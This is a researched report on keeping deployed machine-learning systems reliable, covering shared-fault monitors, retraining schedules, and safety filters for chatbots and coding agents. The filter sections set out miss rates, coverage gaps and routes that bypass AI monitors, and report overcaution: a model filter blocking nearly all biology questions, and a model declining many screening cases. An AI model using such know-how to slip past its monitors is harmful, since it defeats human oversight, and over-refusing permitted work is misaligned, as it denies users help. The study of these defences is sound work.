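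Simplex is vulnerable to such failures if its parts share sensors. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. Suppose the warehouse robot's only distance sensor reports a wall 4 metres away when it is actually 1.5 metres away. The complex controller keeps driving. The decision module calculates that there is plenty of room to stop, so it never gives control to the safety controller, even though the safety controller is able to brake.

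Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of a good monitor. Imagine a robot that overlooks an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, with a monitor that misses one in 100 of those errors. If the two fail independently, both miss the obstacle once in 100,000 encounters. Now suppose a tenth of the robot's errors come from a dirty camera that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of these. The probability that both fail becomes

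0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

or about once in 9,200 encounters. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors would improve this only to about once in 9,900. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help far more.

Separate sensors may still share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists clocks, calibration, processors, power supplies and training data among the things they can share. In the Cruise crash, the car's body blocked much of its lidar's view of the pedestrian, which contributed to the wrong diagnosis and so to the wrong fallback. The blocked view didn't affect the wheel-slip monitor because it used a different physical signal. Fu and colleagues similarly give their safety channel dedicated sensors and a separate network.

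A software fallback can fail along with the system it replaces if both use the same faulty data. If the lender's credit-bureau link fills missing scores with zeros, rolling back to last month's model won't help, because that model receives the same zeros. The scorecard based on income and debts would still work, unless those figures come through the same broken link.

Engineers can look for shared faults by creating them on purpose, a method called *fault injection*. They might cover a camera, delay its data or disconnect the network, and check whether the alarm still sounds and the fallback still works. For a fleet, they would need to do this to many simulated vehicles at once, since a test on a single car would not have revealed Waymo's backlog.

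## The case for retraining on a schedule

An operator who retrains a model every month doesn't have to detect drift first or choose an alarm threshold, and a run of chance errors can't trigger unnecessary retraining. Staff know in advance when they will need computers and reviewers, and an auditor can check that the operator retrained the model twelve times last year. Retraining can also repair the model, whereas an alarm only prompts someone to look for a repair.

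*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022. Seven indicated that frequent retraining took care of slow, expected drift. One, whose cybersecurity team retrained its model every day, said the team had never dealt with a stale model. The engineers had less confidence in alarms. One said nobody knew where to set the thresholds, and another estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action.

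The interviews can't show how well retraining works. Shankar and colleagues recruited people who were responsible for retraining models regularly, and a team that retrains every day never sees how its model would perform without that retraining. They also list missing and corrupted data as more frequent problems than slow drift, and retraining can make those problems worse.

More recent papers still describe scheduled retraining as normal practice. According to *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), periodic retraining is the most common method in research on predicting failures in IT systems. *When to Retrain* (2026) describes it as the common default in production, partly because little evidence shows when a smarter trigger does better. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) calls both fixed schedules and fixed drift thresholds "simple but brittle",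 because a setting that suits one period can cause too many or too few updates in another.

### The retraining cycle

The cycle starts with collecting labels, because a daily refit adds nothing without new ones. A later version of the interview study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), describes how hard they can be to get. One engineer at a finance company waited at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes received none. Another company hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day.

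The team then chooses a data window. A *sliding window* keeps only recent cases, while a *full-history* window keeps everything. Suppose a lender's default rate is near 20% and rising by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the lender learns the outcomes of 400 loans a month. If it estimates the current rate from the last month alone, the typical error is 2.0 percentage points, almost all from chance. With 36 months of data, the error is 1.9 points, mostly because the data are old. With 12 months, the error is 0.9 points. If defaults also follow a yearly cycle, the window needs to include the same month of the previous year.

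Next, the team refits the model and any steps that prepare its data. One engineer described a feature that sorted values into ranges and became useless as the data changed. A lender that groups applicants by income would have the same problem if inflation moved nearly everyone into the top group.

The team should then compare the new model with the current one on recent cases that neither model was trained on. Evidently AI, which sells monitoring software, considers a schedule good enough to start with, but warns that a team without a solid evaluation procedure may release a worse model. Many of the interviewed engineers added past failures to their test data so that a new version would not repeat them.

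Several companies released new versions in stages, starting with a small share of users. Some first ran the new model in *shadow mode*, where it makes predictions on live cases but users don't see them. Shadow mode doesn't work well for recommendations, because users can't click on something they never see. Teams also kept an older or simpler version that they could restore. Engineers reviewed the results and approved each stage even when the retraining was automatic, so a frequent schedule can take a lot of staff time.

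### Recalibration and incremental updating

Full retraining fits a new model to the chosen data. *Recalibration* keeps the old model and adjusts its probabilities, often with the formula

log-odds of new probability = α + β × log-odds of old probability

The team estimates α and β from recent outcomes. In the earlier example of label shift, every applicant's odds of default doubled. Setting β to 1 and α to log 2 corrects all the predictions, so an old estimate of 50% becomes 67%.

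Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs much less data than a full refit. But with a positive β, it never changes the model's ranking of applicants. If self-employed applicants have become riskier than salaried ones with the same score, the lender needs to retrain the model or add a feature.

Davis and colleagues (2022) point out that retraining on recent patients discards what the old model had learned, can overfit, and may do no better than recalibration. They expect unstable results to be a greater concern at small hospitals, which have fewer patients to learn from.

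*Incremental updating* starts from the current model and changes its parameters a little with each new case or batch. A bank might update its fraud model every night using the cases it confirmed that day. This usually takes less computation than a full refit, but the model can gradually lose older patterns. If each nightly update gives the new data a weight of 10%, a pattern from one night keeps only about 4% of its influence after 30 more updates, so the model could lose almost all it learned about holiday fraud by the following December.

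Constant change also makes a model harder to test, because the version that passed the test is soon replaced. Davis and colleagues (2024) list validation, policy and user acceptance as concerns about models that learn continuously in hospitals.

### How often to retrain

The engineers in the interviews retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One engineer described the choice as "finger to the wind". One team's retraining took three or four hours, so the team started a new run whenever the last one finished.

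A simple calculation can improve on this. It requires the cost of a refit and the cost of an outdated model in the same units, as in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023). Suppose each refit costs c, and the daily loss from an outdated model grows by a for each day since the last update. After t days, the model loses at a rate of at per day. Over an interval of T days, the total loss is aT²/2. Adding the cost of one refit and dividing by T gives

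mean daily cost = c/T + aT/2

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. The cost is lowest where the derivative, −c/T² + a/2, equals zero, so the best interval is

T = √(2c/a)

If a refit costs $2,000 and the daily loss grows by $10 each day, the best interval between refits is √(4,000/10) = 20 days. The average cost is then $200 a day, half for refits and half for losses from the outdated model.

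| Interval | Refits, per day | Outdated model, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,000 | $5 | $2,005 |
| 10 days | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 20 days | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 40 days | $50 | $200 | $250 |

Retraining at half or twice the ideal interval costs only 25% more than the minimum. Because the formula contains a square root, a team can overestimate or underestimate a by a factor of four and still stay within that 25%. This helps explain why a rough guess can work well in practice, although in this example retraining every day would cost ten times the minimum.

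A team can estimate *a* from old data. ML in Production, a practitioner's blog, suggests testing two models on today's cases, one trained on data from six months ago and the other on data from last month. If the older model loses $1,500 more a day and its data are 150 days older, *a* is $1,500 divided by 150, or $10.

Label delay adds a cost that more frequent retraining can't remove. If the newest labelled cases are 30 days old when a model is released, the model starts 30 days out of date, which adds $300 a day in losses. The best retraining interval is still 20 days, but the mean cost rises to $500 a day. Getting labels ten days sooner would save $100 a day, whereas retraining every ten days would cost $50 a day more. Training and release time has the same effect as label delay, because the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is ready.

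### When decay is not steady

Many models don't decay at a steady rate. Suppose a sudden change happens once every 50 days on average, at random times, and each one costs $500 a day until the next refit. The expected daily loss still grows by $500/50 = $10 for each day since the last refit, so 20 days remains the best fixed interval. Most 20-day cycles pass without a change, but a change just after a refit costs nearly $10,000 by the next refit. An operator who can't afford such a loss needs a shorter interval or a quicker way to respond.

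Some models lose little accuracy without retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested retail sales models on 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. He compared frequent retraining, less frequent retraining and no retraining over a test year. For most models, forecast error grew by less than 5% even without retraining. On the weekly data, retraining less often improved accuracy. But on the daily data, longer intervals between retraining made the estimated ranges around each forecast less accurate, and shops use these ranges to decide how much spare stock to hold.

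Zanotti attributes the results to stable demand. Some of the models also received recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts could follow changes in demand without retraining. For a business like this, *a* might be $0.10 instead of $10, which would lengthen the best interval from 20 days to 200.

Retraining at equal intervals is wasteful if the world is stable and the only reason to retrain is to learn from more data. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, studied models whose expected error never rises as they receive more data. They proved that refitting each time the number of cases doubles (after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) keeps the total expected error to at most twice that of refitting after every case. A million cases would need about 20 refits. The proof covers an ideal case in which the labels contain no errors and some available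 model fits them perfectly.

A retraining schedule can also have unequal intervals under drift. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) forecasts how well the current model and future refits will perform, then weighs the expected gain from retraining against its cost, allowing for uncertainty. A summary of this approach by the payments company Cash App, also titled *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, writes a schedule as a list of ones for "retrain" and zeros for "wait". A lender could schedule a refit soon after a new lending law takes effect, then wait longer before the next one.

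### What retraining can break

Davis and colleagues (2022) warn that a successful tool can cause its own updates to remove useful signals, because it changes the outcomes it later learns from. If a hospital's model flags patients who are likely to die and doctors save some of them, the records will include high-risk patients who survived. A retrained model may then learn that their symptoms are harmless and stop flagging similar patients.

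In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on a mortality model's predictions and how well the treatment worked. After they retrained the model once, with its threshold set to detect 90% of deaths, its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell by between 9% and 39%. The size of the loss in a real hospital is uncertain because the researchers had to assume how doctors would respond.

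A hospital can reduce this problem by recording when a prediction changed a patient's treatment. A lender has a related problem because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of them for small loans, but some would default.

Retraining can also bring corrupted data into the model. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly labeled the training images in a standard ten-class dataset (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2017). Their neural networks still learned every training label, but were right on only about 10% of new images, the same as guessing. Real corruption is rarely so complete, but the experiment shows that a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the labels are correct.

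Testing on separate data reveals such a failure only if those data are clean. If the broken credit-bureau link affects both the training and test data, the new model may still pass the test. The lender should therefore check for missing or impossible values before each refit and keep a test set that staff have verified by hand. If the data fail these checks, the lender should postpone the refit.

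A model that is more accurate overall can still make new errors. For example, an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 cases might correct 50 old errors and introduce 30 new ones. Those 30 can do disproportionate harm if users had learned to trust the old model on such cases.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Both versions got the same questions, so at least 33% of the answers went from right to wrong. GPT-3.5 improved on the task over the same period. OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, so the experiment shows the risk of updating a model but can't isolate the effect of retraining.

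A team can find such regressions by comparing the old and new models case by case and examining every new error in an important group. It can also refuse to release a model that fails any case on a fixed list, such as a scan with an obvious brain bleed. A strict list may block an update that would help most users, so someone has to decide which errors are unacceptable.

### Updates to medical devices

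These checks cost more in medicine, where a manufacturer may need to collect expert labels, test the model on patients from several hospitals, document the results and inform users. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the FDA. If these requirements raise the cost of an update from $2,000 to $200,000 and a stays at $10, the best interval between updates grows from 20 days to 200.

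A predetermined change control plan can reduce this cost. Under the FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, the plan should have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol.

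For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain an X-ray model twice a year on images from new scanners, and to release it only if it detects at least 95% of fractures in a protected test set. If the plan reduced the cost of each update from $200,000 to $50,000, the best interval would fall from 200 days to 100. Scheduled retraining suits such a plan because the manufacturer can describe the procedure in advance. Unexpected changes, such as a new disease, are harder to plan for, and a change that the plan doesn't cover may still need a separate review.

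Hospitals that buy a model may have little control over its updates, and some licences forbid even local recalibration (Davis and colleagues, 2022). It can help if the model's owner updates it on a schedule. The American College of Surgeons, for example, updates its surgical risk models twice a year. Its online calculator displays a banner about recent updates, so surgeons know why a patient's estimated risk may have changed.

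## The case for filtering outputs and actions

Monitoring and retraining aim to keep the model accurate, while filtering aims to stop its mistakes from causing harm. Supporters of filtering argue that a mistake can hurt someone only through the model's answers, decisions or movements, so checking these before they take effect can prevent the harm whatever caused the mistake.

Suppose a hospital's model recommends 10 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and a software update starts sending it weights in pounds. For an 80 kg patient, the recommended dose jumps from 800 mg to about 1,760 mg. A filter that blocks doses above the drug's 1,000 mg maximum stops the error on the first such patient. It needs no labels or sample of normal data, and it would work equally well if a bad refit had caused the error. A drift detector might need data from dozens of patients to detect the change, and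 a refit scheduled for next month would come too late.

### Classifiers for text

Rules for text are rarely as simple as a maximum dose, so developers train a second model to check the first one's output. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is an early example. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes it and its successors as small language models trained to classify requests and answers by type of hazard.

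Anthropic, which develops Claude, trains its *constitutional classifiers* on examples generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

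Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. While the model writes, a *linear probe* calculates a weighted sum of its internal activations at each token and turns it into a harmfulness score. The system averages recent scores, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores, both expressed as log-odds:

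final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In the team's example, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Over a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. The team ran this test in shadow mode, without refusing anyone.

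Combining a probe that uses the model's own activations with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. These results suggest that the probe is less likely to share the model's blind spots than its reliance on the model's activations might imply.

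The team compared four designs, including its own version of the first system. Paid testers tried to extract weapons-related answers. The team counted an attack as high-risk if it drew out answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production requests refused | Filter's computing cost (first system = 100) |
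|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the latest system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run one of its models. The improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none. The testers' questions and payments also changed between rounds.

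Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table. These rates count every refusal, including correct ones.

The rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on how cautious the developer wants to be. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Even "What is protein?" triggered it, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had said fewer than 5% of sessions would switch models. That upper bound is far above 0.05%, although a session contains many requests and this filter covers more subjects.

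In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to permit more harmless uses and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The filter still blocks some questions that are very probably harmless, because the company considers missing a weapons request far worse than wrongly refusing a harmless one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reported fewer wrongful refusals in preliminary tests after retraining on harmless topics that an earlier version blocked too often.

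### Filters for an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission before running most of them, but people approved nearly all its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. A model first makes a fast yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the same model reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning.

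The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

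The second stage removes most wrongful blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

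If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter would correctly block 0.83 actions per 1,000 and wrongly block about 4, so only about one block in six would be justified. This many false blocks is tolerable because the agent usually responds to a block by looking for a safer way to proceed, so the work continues. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

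Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the filter blocked 89% of them. Testers became less careful as they saw more requests, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the filter's rate stayed flat.

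The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so careful developers may do better than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. As evidence that the filter is useful, it cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block. But a filter that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would block at least one action in about 10% of 25-action sessions, even if every action were harmless.

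### Abstaining when confidence is low

A model can also filter its own outputs by withholding an answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. As with responding to an alarm, referring a case to a person is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost.

Suppose a bad loan costs a lender $2,000 and a reliable review costs $100. The lender should approve an applicant automatically only if the risk of default is at most 5%. If reviewers are scarce, the lender can approve more applicants automatically but will make more bad loans.

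The method relies on accurate probabilities, and drift can make them inaccurate. In the earlier example of label shift, every applicant's odds of default doubled, so an applicant the model rates at 4% has a true risk of 7.7%. The expected loss is $154, well above the cost of a review, but the model still approves the loan. Abstention therefore works best on cases the model scores as uncertain and does little about confident errors.

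Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports tests of language models as screeners of 200 genetic sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 94 of them (57 toxin stand-ins and 37 harmless sequences), so its error rates cover only the other 106. The model refused these cases outright instead of reporting low confidence, but withholding answers below a confidence threshold creates the same problem. A fair test needs to report both the error rate on answered cases and the share left unanswered.

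### Control barrier functions

Robots can use an action filter called a *control barrier function*. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a robot approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a gain chosen by the engineers. The smaller the clearance, the more slowly it may shrink. With 0.5 m of clearance beyond the safety margin and a gain of 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 2 × 0.5 = 1 m/s. At 0.1 m the limit falls to 0.2 m/s. A robot that always moves at the limit has a clearance of 0.5e^(−2t) metres after t seconds, which is about 7 cm after one second and never reaches zero.

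If the policy requests 1.5 m/s at 0.5 m, the filter usually substitutes the nearest permitted command, 1 m/s. It leaves a request for 0.8 m/s unchanged. The robot can therefore keep working, whereas a Simplex system would switch to its backup controller. The condition holds however much the scene differs from the policy's training data, so engineers don't have to predict how the policy might fail.

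The filters do have to be designed around what the robot can physically do. Slowing along this limit from 1 m/s requires braking at 2 m/s², twice what the warehouse robot in the earlier example could manage. Its engineers would have to lower the gain or cap its speed at 0.5 m/s. As the brakes wear, a filter that was safe at release may start allowing speeds from which the robot can't slow in time.

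Like the decision module in a Simplex system, the filter depends on accurate sensors. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that camera images can leave friction uncertain, and that a target can become outdated while the robot is still computing its movement.

### Plausible but wrong outputs

A filter can stop only the errors it can detect. When the hospital's system sends weights in pounds, a 40 kg patient who should receive 400 mg is prescribed about 880 mg. That dose is below the maximum, so the filter allows it. A lower limit would stop it, but would also block correct doses for heavier patients.

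A wrong diagnosis can read as fluently as a right one, and Anthropic's weapons filters aren't designed to detect the difference. A control barrier function can keep a robot's arm from hitting a table even when the gripper misses the object it was meant to grasp. Gao and colleagues use a missed grasp as an example, and note that even successful washing motions don't prove that a cup is clean. To catch these errors, a filter needs an independent source of facts, such as the patient's previously recorded weight or a touch sensor in the gripper.

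### Patterns across steps

Some harmful outcomes result from steps that each look acceptable. A lender's filter might approve each loan because it falls within set limits, even though half the money goes to one industry. A software agent might read a confidential file and later send data to an outside address, and each action could be routine on its own.

Supporters reply that a filter doesn't have to judge each step alone. Claude Code's filter receives the earlier tool calls as well as the proposed one. In the comparison of constitutional classifiers, judging requests and answers together cut the rate of high-risk attacks from about 19 to 9 per million attempts. Other systems try to predict a violation from the steps so far.

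Yang's *AgentTrust* records each session and compares it with seven known dangerous sequences. It also checks individual actions against 170 rules, and it can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or request a review. It gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios, typically within a few milliseconds, but assigned the expected level of risk in only 73.7%. Yang wrote both the system and the scenarios. On a further 630 scenarios, it gave the expected verdict in 96.7%, but only after Yang had patched the rules. Comparing sessions with known sequences also cannot detect new ones.

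### Which actions the filter checks

A filter can't stop an action that never reaches it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and work out which ones a control can check from different positions. A basic gateway between the agent and its online tools is certain to check one. A control inside the *harness*, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, checks five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13. Some of the remaining routes depend on how the operator sets up the system.

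Every control outside the kernel misses the same five routes, so adding a gateway to a harness control gives more detail about some actions but still leaves those five uncovered. A kernel control, however, has less information for judging whether an action was appropriate, because it can record that a program opened a file but not which tool or session the action belonged to.

Toyoda and colleagues tested eight arrangements with 15 scripted actions covering four of the routes, and the results matched their predictions for the controls outside the kernel. The kernel-level product in the test monitored only certain kinds of event, so it checked just seven of the 15 actions and none of the seven tool calls. The coverage figures for the other 11 routes come from analysis of the designs.

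In this study, "checked" means only that an action passed through the control, which might still misclassify it. The share of an agent's dangerous actions that a filter stops is therefore the share it checks multiplied by the share of those it blocks. If it checks 60% and blocks 89% of those, it stops about 53%. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. For example, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without running the filter, since the user can review and reverse those edits later.

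### Filters on new data

A learned filter is a model, so its accuracy can change when the data change. Claude Code's filter missed 17% of real dangerous actions but only 5.7% of synthetic examples of data leaks. The gap shows that a result on one set may not hold on another. It doesn't isolate the effect of using real rather than synthetic data, because the two sets also contain different kinds of action.

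Refusal rates also vary. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier designs on a public collection of chatbot conversations, usually aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%. In production, those designs had refusal rates between 0.036% and 0.073%. Fable 5's filters switched to a weaker model in 100% of cases on the ProgramBench benchmark and at varying rates on others, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

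Attackers can also create new data deliberately. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's filter with synthetic attacks, the filter missed 12%. Anthropic strengthened the filter, and Apollo tested it on attacks its developers had no access to. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell to 7%. Filters therefore need updates and regression tests like any other model, and an update can increase wrongful refusals. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of these refusals as it adapted Fable 5's filters to new threats.

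These tests show that a filter's accuracy depends on its data, but none follows an unchanged filter over months of use, so they don't measure how quickly filters degrade in practice.

### The trigger rate as a drift signal

A filter can also help detect drift, because operators can track how often it triggers without waiting for labels. If a filter flags an average of 0.05% of 100,000 daily requests, it produces about 50 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 7 if requests are independent. A day with 80 flags would therefore deserve investigation. A CUSUM chart could detect a smaller but lasting rise.

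In the hospital, the filter normally blocks doses only for patients heavier than 100 kg. After the change to pounds, it blocks them for everyone above about 45 kg. The sudden rise in blocked doses could lead staff to the faulty data link, and so protect the 40 kg patient whose dose passed the filter.

The trigger rate is an ambiguous signal, though. The 85% fall in Fable 5's biology-related switches came from a new filter, not from a change in what users asked, so an operator needs to record every update alongside the rate. The rate may not change if the filter misses a new kind of harmful output. Tracking the rate also requires a period of normal operation for comparison, so a filter used this way loses the advantage of not needing one.

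## Does a shift in the data predict a fall in performance?

Monitors that need no labels are fast, but their speed helps little if most of the changes they detect are harmless or if they miss the harmful ones. Supporters of these monitors point out that models tend to do worse on populations unlike those they were trained on. Sceptics reply that this tendency is too unreliable to act on, and Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between drift metrics and real performance loss as weak.

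Suppose a hospital's new X-ray machines print a logo in the corner of each image. Every image changes, but a model that ignores the corner works as well as before. If the hospital instead adopts a broader definition of pneumonia, the images look the same, but the model misses patients whom doctors now diagnose with it.

The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of how much performance will fall. Leest and colleagues note that a failed database join can empty a group of columns with little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating another feature may harm the model badly.

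### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that an operator can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy after a shift just by collecting more unlabelled data. Suppose the operator knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and outcomes and the new distribution of inputs. The operator can still work out the classifier's accuracy on the new data only by making assumptions about the shift that leave a single possible P(Y | X). Without such assumptions, the same new inputs are compatible with many error rates.

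The lender from the earlier label-shift example faces this problem. Its model flags 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers. It used to flag 20% of applicants and misjudge 16%. This quarter it flags 25%. If the change is due to label shift, the default rate is now 30%, and the model would misjudge 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19% of applicants.

The result is different under covariate shift, where the lender gets more applicants of the flagged kind but the default rate in each group stays the same. On the old data, 60% of flagged applicants default and 10% of the others do. If flagged applicants now make up 25% of the total, the model misjudges 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5% of applicants.

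| Assumed cause | New default rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 30% | 19% |
| Covariate shift | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Concept drift | Unknown | Unknown |

If the lender tolerates a rise of two percentage points, the shift is harmful under the first assumption and harmless under the second, even though the monitor receives the same data in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell-shaped classes, in which any method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

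An estimate can still be good when its assumption holds. Garg and colleagues' own method, *average thresholded confidence*, starts with labelled data from before the shift. If the model is wrong on 16% of these cases, the method finds the confidence level that 16% of them fall below. If 21% of new cases fall below that level, it estimates an error rate of 21%. On various image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts, because it relies on a stable relationship between confidence and errors. If the hospital broadens its definition of pneumonia, the model's confidence doesn't change, so the estimate doesn't change either.

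A performance estimate that assumes the wrong cause of a data shift can be worse than no estimate. Leest and colleagues tested two ways to estimate the performance of a model that predicts which users will leave a music-streaming service. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to old, labelled users who resemble the current ones, which suits a real change in the mix of users. *Optimal transport* pairs each current user with an old one and uses the old user's label, which suits a fault that changes the recorded data but not the users. The team simulated a drop in user activity, a failed join that set activity to zero for half the users, and both together. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

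| What changed | Assuming the score hasn't changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well on the change it was designed for. When both changes happened together, assuming that the score had stayed the same would have been more accurate than using the methods' estimates. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on old labelled data, which generally improved the estimates in their tests. This requires records of what went wrong inside the pipeline, and it still can't reveal a change in how outcomes depend on the true inputs.

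### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied the large natural shift in data that came with the pandemic. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a group of three hospital sites in Mississauga, Ontario. They compared the measured performance of a model for detecting 14 findings, such as pneumonia, with the results of three drift detectors. All three detectors used maximum mean discrepancy, the two-sample test described earlier. One compared compressed versions of the images, another compared the model's outputs, and the third combined the two.

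For the pandemic itself, the team plotted the combined detector against the model's average AUC across the findings. The AUC stayed fairly stable through the first wave. The detector signalled drift, after a delay, both when COVID-19 arrived and when the first wave ended. Some delay was inevitable because each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, and the team lengthened the periods when there were too few patients.

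Kore and colleagues conclude that measuring performance is a poor way to detect drift, and that hospitals should monitor input data as well. A sceptic could use the same result to argue that drift is a poor predictor of performance. Both conclusions are fair, because the detector raised an alarm about a real change that doctors could also see, but the change had no clear effect on the model's average score.

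The stable score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It measures how well the model recognised its 14 findings, not whether it helped doctors with a new disease. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect such software. Averages can also hide losses. When the team changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings changed more.

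In other simulated shifts, detection depended heavily on which patients the team added. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector detected the shift when the team replaced 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, or for inpatients, the team had to replace 30%. The team could not explain the difference. The model's AUC barely changed in most of these tests, so the shifts that were easiest to detect were not the ones that harmed performance most.

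Detection also depended on sample size. When the team added more men, the detector raised an alarm with samples of 4,000 images once the addition reached 40%. With 500 images, it didn't come close to raising one, even at 50%. Trillium averaged about 130 usable images a day over the study period, so it would need a month to collect 4,000, and a small clinic could need a year or more.

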